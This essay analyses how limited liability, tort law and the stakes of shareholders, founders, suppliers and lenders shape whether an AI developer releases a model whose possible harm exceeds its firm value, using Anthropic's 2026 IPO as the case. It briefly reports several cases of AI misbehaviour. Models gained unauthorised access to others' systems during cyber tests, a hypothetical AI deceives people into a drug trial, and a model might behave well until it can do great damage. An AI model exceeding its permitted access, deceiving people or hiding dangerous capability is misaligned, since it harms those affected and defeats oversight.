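# Investor and Board Incentives When a Model Release Could Do More Harm Than the Company Is Worth

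## When one model release can do more harm than the company is worth

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing its business, its finances and the risks to buyers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Alongside ordinary warnings about rivals and regulators, it told investors that sufficiently advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic attributed this concern to people inside the company as well as to outside researchers and policymakers, according to the passage in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

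Anthropic also warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said it may delay a model, restrict access to it or never release it if evaluations show a need for more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, as paraphrased in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). So Anthropic may lose business when it holds back a model, even if that model might do more damage than anyone could pay for.

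Warnings of this kind are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list risks partly so that buyers cannot later sue over a danger nobody mentioned. In *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words of risks in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

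### Shares, limited liability and firm value

A share is a portion of ownership in a company. Its holder has a claim on any profits the company pays out, can sell the share, and usually has a vote on who runs the company. Some shares carry the claim on profits without the vote. In November, Anthropic sold about 1.103 billion shares to the public at $83 each, while existing shareholders sold about 24 million of theirs (Anthropic, 2026). At the same price, the company sold about $26.0 billion of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), those seven got the same claim on profits as the public but generally no vote.

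Limited liability means that shareholders are not personally liable for the company's debts or for the harm it does. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at the offer price paid $8,300. If a court one day ordered Anthropic to pay $10 trillion, she could lose the $8,300, but nobody could take her house to cover the rest. The rule is useful because few people would put savings into a business they do not control if its mistakes could ruin them.

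Shareholders together can lose at most the firm value, which is the market value of the company's shares. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, at $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a value of $1.3 trillion at practically the same price. The difference must come from the number of shares counted, about 18 billion for the higher value and about 13.4 billion for the lower. The higher count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

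A company's value can also change quickly. In April, investors valued Anthropic at around $380 billion. Shortly before noon on its first day of trading in November, it was worth $2.01 trillion, and by evening it had lost a quarter of a trillion dollars. A disaster costing $1 trillion would have exceeded the company's value in April, but would have equaled a little over half of its value at the end of that day.

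Anthropic could not pay victims out of its firm value, which reflects what buyers think the company's future profits are worth. A disaster that investigators traced to a Claude model would shrink those profits just as the claims came in. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion in October. The share sales brought in about $117.6 billion more before fees, for a total of roughly $250 billion, or a seventh of firm value. Suppliers also have claims on that money. Mills reports $750 billion in computing commitments.

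### Boards and the decisions at issue

A company's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, approves budgets and large commitments, and oversees the company's risks, while managers make the daily decisions. In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, so a director who wants to stay has reason to care about the share price. At Anthropic, however, a trust intended to have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board.

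A company must decide whether to release a model, how long to delay it, whom to give access and on what terms, and how much to spend on safeguards such as testing, monitoring and security. These decisions are partly substitutes, so a company that spends more on testing may need a shorter delay. Giving a few customers early access can also let the company earn some revenue during testing.

Anthropic combined these choices in its handling of Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reported in April, in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, that Mythos was the first model Anthropic had publicly judged too risky for general release. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its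 announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Holding a model back need not be a pure loss. Nolan thought the Mythos decision might pay off in the long run, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety.

The board may leave these decisions to executives. Anthropic's published rules for dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, give the chief executive and a designated officer the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the release plan that follows, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board and the trust must both give explicit approval when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose unavoidable risks anyway and Anthropic's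 add relatively little. A board committee on safety and risk also helps oversee the work.

Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, asks readers to imagine a launch for which the company has promised delivery dates and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, boards have the finance chief calculate what a 90-day delay would cost, including continuing computing bills and the effect on staff pay. The power to order a delay is of little use if the delay would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic has conceded part of this difficulty, Mills reports, telling investors that its success depends on building the best models and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability" to put matching safety measures in place.

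### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours while the owner keeps the profit. AI developers have already caused small externalities. During cybersecurity tests, four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems, and in one incident the model reached an individual's personal information, according to Mills.

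Prospectus law does little about harm to the public, because it exists to protect people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. He argues that railway manias led to the prospectus for investors, and that AI calls for a second one for everyone else. The filing's wording partly supports him. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for its safety measures and said this "could adversely affect our business".

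Competitors would bear some of the cost of an accident. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation across the whole industry, including Anthropic. A careless company therefore does not pay for all the commercial damage it causes, let alone the non-commercial harm.

Estimates made for other purposes give an idea of how large the rest could be. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the pandemic's cost to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. Roughly half was lost output, and the remainder was the value they placed on deaths and damaged health. The total is nine times Anthropic's firm value at the end of its first trading day.

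Estimates of the cost of cyberattacks on infrastructure vary widely. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the University of Cambridge and the insurance market Lloyd's, modelled an attack on power generators that left 15 American states and Washington, DC without electricity. It estimated the cost at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that a hypothetical attack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

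These estimates measure what such events would cost whatever their cause, and none of them concerns AI specifically. They are relevant because Anthropic told investors that its most capable models could already give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, as ABC News reported, and that attackers have used AI to find software vulnerabilities and write malware. Only the payments attack and the pandemic would cost more than Anthropic was worth in November. Even the worst version of the blackout would cost less than that, although the mildest would use up nearly all the cash the company had.

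### Three sizes of harm

Liability works tolerably well when the harm is smaller than the company's value. Victims sue, the company pays, its shares are worth a little less than they would have been, and the owners have a reason to want more care next time. For example, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement was less than 0.1% of the November firm value.

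But it works only if somebody has a legal claim. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that AI "has the potential to concentrate power and wealth" in ways that harm society, and it is hard to see who would sue over that, or whom they would sue.

Suppose the courts still functioned after a $16 trillion loss and held Anthropic responsible for it. The company would go bankrupt, and the victims would divide what remained. Even if they collected the company's entire $1.75 trillion value, they would get about 11 cents for each dollar of harm. From its cash alone, they would get less than two cents. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Shareholders would lose the same amount in a $2 trillion disaster as in a $16 trillion one, which is why limited liability can weaken the incentive to take care. Third-party liability insurance, which pays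 outsiders whom a company has harmed, could in principle cover the rest, but Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry may be too small to do so.

A developer may owe little even when its model contributes to a large harm. If a terrorist group used a model to help make a pathogen, a court would have to decide how much blame to assign the developer, and might assign very little. The owners could then keep most of their money, even though the harm was many times what the company was worth.

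A model release could do so much harm that no court or investor is left. Human extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse of government would also count. No one could bring a claim afterward, so the prospect of damages cannot deter anyone, however the law divides them between the company and its shareholders. This would be true even if the company were worth more.

If a release killed everyone, directors and investors would die too, which gives them a personal reason for caution that they lack when only strangers are harmed. How much this would restrain them is uncertain. The owners would keep the profits of a successful release while sharing the danger with some eight billion people, and they may believe that a competitor will build the same thing whatever they do. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.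 Measures to prevent harm on this scale have to take effect before the release.

A board rarely knows in advance how much harm it is risking. The same model might cause a few lawsuits or, with some small probability, a pandemic, and directors have to choose between release and delay before they find out. Founders, investors and lawmakers have devised various arrangements to influence that choice. Some change what investors and boards want to do, while others change only what they are allowed to do. For example, a law that made owners pay for more of the harm would give them a reason to prefer the safer course. A trust with the power to replace directors could block a release, but the shareholders would still want it and would have a strong incentive to look for a way around the trust.

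## Why limited liability weakens the incentive to take care

Someone who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, just as if the damage had been $30,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, built a model of accidents on this observation. In it, a party that might cause an accident chooses how much to spend on care, written x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. If an accident does harm H, the total cost to society is

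x + p(x)·H

A company whose shareholders can lose at most the firm value V will instead try to minimise

x + p(x)·min(H, V)

where min(H, V) is the smaller of the two amounts. If V is at least as large as H, the two expressions are identical, and the company chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. If V is smaller, the company stops too early. Society gains from another dollar of care as long as the dollar cuts expected harm by more than a dollar. The company gains only if the dollar cuts its own expected loss by that much. When H is twenty times V, that takes a twenty times larger fall in the probability of an accident.

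Shavell wrote about assets, but firm value is the better measure for a listed company because shareholders lose it in a disaster, even though victims cannot collect most of it.

A judgment-proof company may also do something dangerous that it should not do even with great care. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it would never have to pay more than the $100 million. Releasing the model is an AI developer's equivalent of building the plant.

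### A worked example

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can release a model that has a 98% chance of earning it $100 billion and a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would do $20 trillion of harm, wipe out the developer's value and leave it with no earnings from the model.

Shareholders who weigh each outcome by its probability expect to gain $98 billion (98% of $100 billion) and lose $20 billion (2% of $1 trillion), for a net gain of $78 billion. Society expects the same $98 billion gain but a $400 billion loss (2% of $20 trillion), for a net loss of $302 billion. The shareholders would favor release at any probability of disaster below about 9.1%, where (1 − p) × $100 billion equals p × $1 trillion, but release is worthwhile for society only below about 0.5%.

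Suppose a $30 billion safeguard would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. Shareholders would be one percentage point less likely to lose a $1 trillion company and $100 billion of earnings. That reduction is worth only $11 billion to them, so they would not pay for the safeguard, although it is worth $201 billion to society. Even with the safeguard, the release would cost society $131 billion on average, so a board acting for everyone would hold the model back until it could reduce the risk further.

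Limited liability also encourages care in one small way. If a company goes bankrupt, its victims would otherwise have received the money it spent on care, so they have in effect paid for part of that care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, credits this point to Beard and describes the effect as a subsidy for care. In theory, the subsidy could even make a poor company too careful. In the example it hardly matters, because shareholders escape the cost of the $30 billion safeguard only in the 1% of cases where disaster strikes despite it, so the safeguard effectively costs them $29.7 billion.

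### Strict liability and negligence

So far the example has assumed strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the more common rule of negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. A company can rule out a ruinous judgment under negligence by taking enough care, whereas extra care only makes one less likely under strict liability.

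If a court would accept the $30 billion safeguard as reasonable care, a company that installed it would keep its value even after a disaster. The company would expect to earn $99 billion before paying for the safeguard, compared with $78 billion without it. The safeguard is therefore worth $21 billion to shareholders under negligence, nearly twice as much as under strict liability, but still less than it costs. A company worth $1.5 trillion would buy it under negligence, while under strict liability a company would have to be worth more than $2.9 trillion to do so.

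In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and the company's lawyers could use that possibility to argue against colleagues who wanted to skip tests.

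Shavell models care as effort rather than money, largely to keep the mathematics simple. A negligence rule still performs better in the worked example, where the safeguard costs money.

But if courts look only at precautions when judging negligence, the company in the example could install the safeguard, release the model and owe nothing, even though the release would cost society $131 billion on average. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that negligence law cannot hold a company liable for the decision to release a model when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He expects juries to treat a reckless model release similarly.

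### Shares as options

Economists who study company finance arrived at the same incentive by thinking about debt. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, treat the shareholders of an indebted company as holders of a call option on the business, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to buy it at a fixed price, which here is the amount of the debt. If the business is worth more than it owes, the shareholders pay the debt and keep the rest. Otherwise they leave the business to the lenders.

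Options become more valuable when the outcome is more uncertain. Take a company with assets of $100 million and debts of $80 million. If it plays safe, the shareholders have $20 million. Suppose it instead takes a gamble that leaves it with either $160 million or $40 million, with equal probability. The company's assets still average $100 million, but the shareholders get $80 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $40 million. Their extra $20 million comes from the lenders, whose average repayment falls from $80 million to $60 million. This is called risk-shifting, and Jensen and Meckling compare it to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose little of their own.

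Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders who expect the owner to gamble with their money will pay less for the company's bonds, so the owner bears the cost. But the people who might die in a pandemic have no contract with the AI developer, so they cannot charge it more for endangering them or make it promise to run more tests. Their claim for damages resembles a loan that they never agreed to make and that falls due only after a disaster.

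### The premises

The case that shareholders' interests lead to reckless releases depends on five premises:

1. A disaster would cost the company at most its firm value.
2. The harm to outsiders would be far larger.
3. Outsiders' gains from the release would not make up for the danger.
4. Shareholders would lose little in the disaster apart from their shares.
5. Holding the model back would make the disaster less likely.

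Limited liability means investors can lose no more than they put into the company, but the company might lose much less than its full value, because a court might award no damages. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes several ways this could happen. Someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI model may never learn that AI was involved. Courts may decide that the developer is not responsible for a criminal's misuse of a model because it was unforeseeable, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability would be unfair or bad for society.

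The first lawsuits over general-purpose models do not settle whether liability would make developers take care to prevent a catastrophe. Many concern suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged, and the families in several cases accuse OpenAI of cutting safety testing short to release a model sooner. OpenAI replied in one case that it had tested the model thoroughly. These cases involve identifiable victims and records of their conversations, evidence that the victims of an engineered pandemic would probably lack.

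If the company had only a one-in-four chance of being held responsible in court, and otherwise kept its firm value, shareholders would accept up to a 29% probability of disaster. The safeguard would be worth $3.5 billion to them, down from $11 billion. Customers might leave even if no court punished the company, and Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of studies which found that companies fear the bad publicity of a lawsuit more than the damages. Losing customers would restore some of the incentive to take care, but it cannot raise shareholders' total loss above firm value.

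### Whether valuable companies are more careful

In the model, a company accepts less risk the more it is worth. For the same earnings, a company worth $100 billion would accept any probability of disaster below 50%, while one worth $4 trillion would accept only a probability below 2.4%. People often argue that a $1 trillion company has too much to lose to gamble, but in the worked example its shareholders still want the release after taking that loss into account. They would be as cautious as society only if the company were worth $20 trillion, as much as the harm.

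Economists have used banks to test the idea that companies with less to lose take more risk. A bank's charter value, or franchise value, is the value of its future profits, which is high when regulation or a strong market position keeps competitors away. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that growing competition had reduced the value of American bank charters, and that banks then took more risk and held less capital because they had less to lose. A 1988 working-paper version describes his data, which covered 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. For years economists generally accepted that banks with high charter values are more careful.

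Some companies with valuable businesses still took large risks before the 2008 financial crisis. AIG, one of three American companies with the highest credit rating, lost more than $100 billion in 2008 on insurance-like contracts tied to risky debt. The Swiss bank UBS lost more than $50 billion, even though its business managing rich people's money was exceptionally profitable. *Franchise Value and Risk-Taking in Modern Banks* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2014) offers an explanation. In their model, a valuable bank has no reason to make a small gamble, because the small profit would not be worth the risk to its main business. But lenders will also lend it more because it is valuable, and with enough borrowed money the gamble becomes large enough to be worth the risk.

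Later data support them more than Keeley. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, De Nicolò (2025) studied American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023 and found that those with higher franchise value later held less capital and had a higher risk of insolvency. His theoretical models still include the incentive Keeley described, but other forces can outweigh it.

Banks are an imperfect comparison, partly because governments guarantee many of their debts. But high valuations help AI developers raise money too, as Anthropic's share sales in November showed. A developer can use the money to train a more capable model, so a valuation that gives its owners more to lose may also increase the harm the developer can do.

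### Gains to outsiders

The example counted only the company's own $100 billion as a benefit to society. But users often value a product at more than they pay for it, and other people may also gain, for example from a new medicine. If the total gain is $500 billion, including the company's share, the expected net gain to society at a 2% probability of disaster is $90 billion, and the release is worth making at any probability below about 2.4%.

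This weakens the case against the shareholders considerably. At a probability of 2%, they are right to want the release, even if for the wrong reasons. Their interests still conflict with society's when the probability is between 2.4% and 9.1%. They also still refuse the $30 billion safeguard, which is now worth $205 billion to society, so large public benefits are a much stronger reason to release a model than to release it without precautions.

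Shareholders would be too cautious only if the ratio of society's gain to the company's gain were larger than the ratio of the harm to firm value. Here the harm is twenty times firm value, so society's total gain would have to be more than $2 trillion. A model that greatly speeds up medical research could produce a gain that large. Shareholders can more easily be too cautious when the possible accident is smaller. If the harm is less than firm value, any substantial benefit to outsiders can make a company that pays for all its accidents too reluctant to release.

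Ramakrishnan uses this point to defend negligence over strict liability. If the company in the example somehow had to pay the full $20 trillion, it would reject any release with more than a 0.5% chance of causing that harm, and the public would lose a release worth $90 billion on average. His own example is a model good at finding software flaws. Publishing it would help some attackers but might help defenders more, and a court applying negligence could weigh the benefit to defenders.

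Liability can also affect safety spending by changing how much a company sells. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model to other businesses. Making the provider liable for accidents gives it a direct reason to invest in safety, but raises its costs and reduces its sales, and lower sales make the investment less worthwhile. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of accident.

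### The investors' own lives

If a release killed everyone, shareholders would lose their lives as well as their shares. Suppose a shareholder would want at least $10,000 to accept an additional one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. If she owned $8,300 of shares, she would gain about $830 from a successful release in the example, since the $100 billion would add a tenth to the firm's value. For $830, she should accept no more than about a 1-in-12,000 chance of extinction, so she would be far more cautious than the 9.1% figure implies.

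A small shareholder also has almost no influence over the release. Someone with $10 million of shares would gain $1 million and, at a rate of $100,000 per percentage point of risk, would accept a 10% chance of extinction, although few people would apply that rate to so large a risk. Founders and large investors have the most to gain from a release and the most influence over it, though their positions also differ from a small shareholder's in other ways.

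Fear for one's own life does even less to prevent disasters that most people would survive. If a pandemic killed one person in a hundred, a release with a 2% chance of causing it would add 1 in 5,000 to a shareholder's chance of dying. She would want $2,000 to accept that risk, far less than the $1 million she might stand to gain. Believing in extinction risk doesn't always stop people either. Dario Amodei, for example, runs Anthropic despite his own high estimate of that risk.

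### The argument that a rival will release anyway

Someone with such a belief might keep building AI because they think others would build it anyway. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that holds back gives up its earnings and may prevent very little harm.

A rival's earlier release can reduce the harm that a second release adds. Suppose a rival's model has already created a 2% chance of a $20 trillion disaster, and a second model would raise it to 2.5%. The second release would add about $100 billion of expected harm, compared with $400 billion for a first release. But its benefits would be smaller too, because many of its customers would otherwise have used the rival's model. If $80 billion of the company's $100 billion in earnings came at the rival's expense, society would gain only about $20 billion. A rival can therefore make a release look reasonable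 to shareholders even when the expected harm to everyone else exceeds the benefits.

Competition also makes waiting more expensive. If losing customers to a rival would cut firm value by $300 billion, shareholders would prefer to release whenever the probability of disaster is below about 36%. Every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, so they might all release even though each would have preferred that nobody did. This may be why Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve any release whose justification relies heavily on the risks from other companies' models.

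Whether the argument holds depends on how close the rivals are and how careful they would be. A company with a year's lead can delay for six months and stay ahead. Its restraint might also persuade competitors to slow down or lawmakers to require it, though a board would find that hard to count on.

Companies can also differ in how dangerous they think a model is. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction. Suppose three developers have similar models with a true risk of 2%, but estimate it at 0.2%, 2% and 6%. Even if all three had to pay for every dollar of harm, the first would release its model because its estimate is below 0.5%, so the most optimistic company would determine the risk everyone faces.

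### How far tort law could deter AI developers

van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the right to sue should supplement regulation and cannot replace it. Besides the difficulty of winning damages, they stress that no award can make a company pay more than it has. They also think tort law may develop too slowly, since a case can take years or even decades and most end in settlements that create no precedent. But they see a role for it while regulation is weak, because the duty to take reasonable care already applies to AI developers without any new law.

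Weil (2024) replied three months later, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, that courts could get around the limit on what a company can pay by charging it for disasters that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss). The company could pay while it was still solvent, and developers who expected such awards would have a reason to avoid the risk.

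Weil's proposal could work quite well for small risks of very large harm, provided that near misses are reasonably common, but it would work badly for the most reckless releases. In the worked example, the expected harm beyond what shareholders can lose is 2% of $19 trillion, or $380 billion. Suppose a release has a one-in-ten chance of producing a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. To make the company expect to pay the full $380 billion, a court would have to award $3.8 trillion, nearly four times what the company is worth. Near misses would have to follow at least 38% of such releases before a $1 trillion company could pay the necessary award. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% and the chance of a near miss were still one in ten, an award of $190 billion would be enough.

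Weil concedes that his approach fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning. A model might behave well until it was capable of enormous damage, in which case there would be no earlier lawsuit. He also accepts that courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and hesitate to award large multiples of the victim's loss. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that using them as he proposes would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that it may be hard to tell which small accidents indicate a larger danger. Weil would prefer legislatures to change the rules in advance and to require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

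Weil and his critics agree that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe well. He argues that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier and with less information, while a jury has at least seen how one system failed. This is a fair reply to people who think regulation avoids the problem, but it does not help with harms that leave no working courts.

Lawsuits also can do little about competition between developers. In an example Weil gives, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI then rushes and releases something harmful. No court would hold Meta responsible, even if its decision started the chain of events.

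The prospect of being sued may also discourage companies from finding out how dangerous their models are. Test results that reveal a danger can help victims prove that the company knew about it, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Weil's strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would make evidence that a model can cause harm even more costly to the company. He also describes how liability could favor the more dangerous form of release. If a developer runs a model on its own computers, its logs may contain evidence that an attacker used it. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used, so the developer may face fewer lawsuits. Although Ramakrishnan defends negligence law against its critics, he concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need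 the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

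## What investors, founders, managers and lenders each stand to lose

In the worked example, the developer's shareholders act as one person and favor the release if the probability of disaster is below 9.1%. Real owners differ in what else they own, how they are paid and whether they also sell something to the company. The buyers in Anthropic's Series H, a private funding round, included venture capital firms such as Lightspeed, managers of household savings such as Fidelity, the Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek, and the chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix.

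### Venture funds

A venture capital fund collects money from pension funds, universities and rich families, buys stakes in young companies and usually closes after about ten years. Most of the stakes do badly, so the fund depends on a few very large wins. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of 20 companies. If 19 fail and one grows a hundredfold, the fund turns $1 billion into $5 billion. If the winner had grown only fivefold, the fund would have lost three-quarters of its clients' money. Its managers therefore have reason to steer every company toward the largest possible payoff.

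Once a fund's stake is worth billions, its managers have something to lose, but how much depends on what the fund paid. Managers commonly keep a fifth of the profits and bear none of their clients' losses. Suppose a fund's only holding is 1% of the $1 trillion developer in the example. If the fund paid $100 million years ago, the managers' share of the profit is already almost $2 billion, and a successful release would add $200 million. They would accept up to a 9.2% chance of disaster, about the same as other shareholders. If the fund paid $9 billion last year, their share is only $200 million and a successful release would double it, so they would accept up to a 50% chance of disaster.

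Fund managers usually put in some of their own money and need a good reputation to raise the next fund, so they are probably more careful than they would be otherwise. But a fund that plans to sell its stake soon has little reason to worry about dangers that would appear after the sale, unless buyers notice them and pay less.

### Founders, employees and managers

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the offer price, that is about $20 billion each. Someone with nearly everything in one company should fear its collapse more than an investor who owns a little of it. Economists often model this fear by assuming that a person values every doubling of wealth equally. For a founder with $20 billion in the developer and $1 billion elsewhere,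 the highest acceptable probability of disaster p then solves

(1 − p)·log 23 + p·log 1 = log 21

where the numbers are the founder's wealth, in billions, after a success, after a disaster and without the release. The answer is about 2.9%. Such a founder is much more cautious than the other shareholders but would still go ahead at the example's 2%.

Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which could make them slightly bolder. If a founder counted only the $4 billion of shares she meant to keep, safe assets would make up more of her wealth, and her limit would rise to about 4.6%. But founders with billions may care more about power, reputation or the company's mission than about money.

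Employees can lose their jobs along with their savings, but they can also sell shares over the years. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a court decision on a lawsuit against Meta's leaders, reports that Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, made about three-quarters of her wealth by selling Meta shares, and that by June 2022 the shares she still held were about 17% of it.

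Options weaken a manager's caution more than shares do. Suppose a manager has options to buy a million shares at $100, today's price. If a release raises the price by 10%, she makes $10 million. If it causes a disaster, her options are worthless, as they would be if the price stayed at $100. On this calculation, she should try any release, however dangerous. If her options let her buy at $50, they would already be worth $50 million, and she would accept at most a 17% chance of disaster. The calculation leaves out the risk that she loses her job and possibly faces a lawsuit. Economists have mostly tested the effect of such pay on bankers.

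### Suppliers that are also investors

Right after Anthropic's share sales in November, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, in shares that carry no general vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Both also sell it computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, however much capacity it uses (Zinner's earlier 2026 article, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

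A supplier that owns shares in the developer can profit from a release through both those shares and new orders. Suppose it owns 13.4% of the developer in the example, and a successful release leads to $50 billion of extra orders, of which it keeps 30% as profit. It would gain $13.4 billion through its shares and $15 billion from the orders, which raises the highest risk of disaster it would accept from 9.1% to 17.5%. In a disaster it would also lose existing orders, which would lower that figure. Google has a further reason to accept delay, since some of the customers Anthropic lost by holding back a model might move to Google's Gemini models.

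Some of the suppliers' financing depends on growth. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion more when Anthropic asks for it, but can defer part of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses targets. About $10 billion of this remains available. Amazon offers up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic held back a model long enough to miss a revenue target, Google could defer part of its funding just when Anthropic's own income was short. Zinner notes that Anthropic has historically exceeded the targets, and he cautions in a later article that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has pressured the company.

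The suppliers can also hurt a customer in other ways. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" because they compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

The chipmaker Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier, landlord, potential lender and shareholder. Anthropic has signed a five-year, $125.2 billion lease for chips that Broadcom developed with Google, and Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion toward the rent (KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, 2026). The loans carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic borrows during a period of breach, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt rather than collecting it in cash (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). In November, Broadcom bought about $1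 billion of Anthropic's shares. A lender would normally prefer a careful borrower, but Broadcom also expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. Anthropic has warned of "potential conflicts of interest".

### Lenders and landlords

An ordinary lender gets no share of the profits from a successful release. Someone who lends $100 billion for a year at 9% interest receives $109 billion however profitable the new model is. If the release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that leaves nothing for lenders, the expected repayment falls to $106.8 billion, and the lender would need 11.2% interest to bring it back to $109 billion. Lenders therefore have a reason to favor caution, and they can write conditions into the loan.

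Lenders' incentives reverse when the borrower can repay only by growing. Anthropic told investors that to meet its computing commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A lender who doubts that the existing business can cover the debt may want the next model released as much as the shareholders do.

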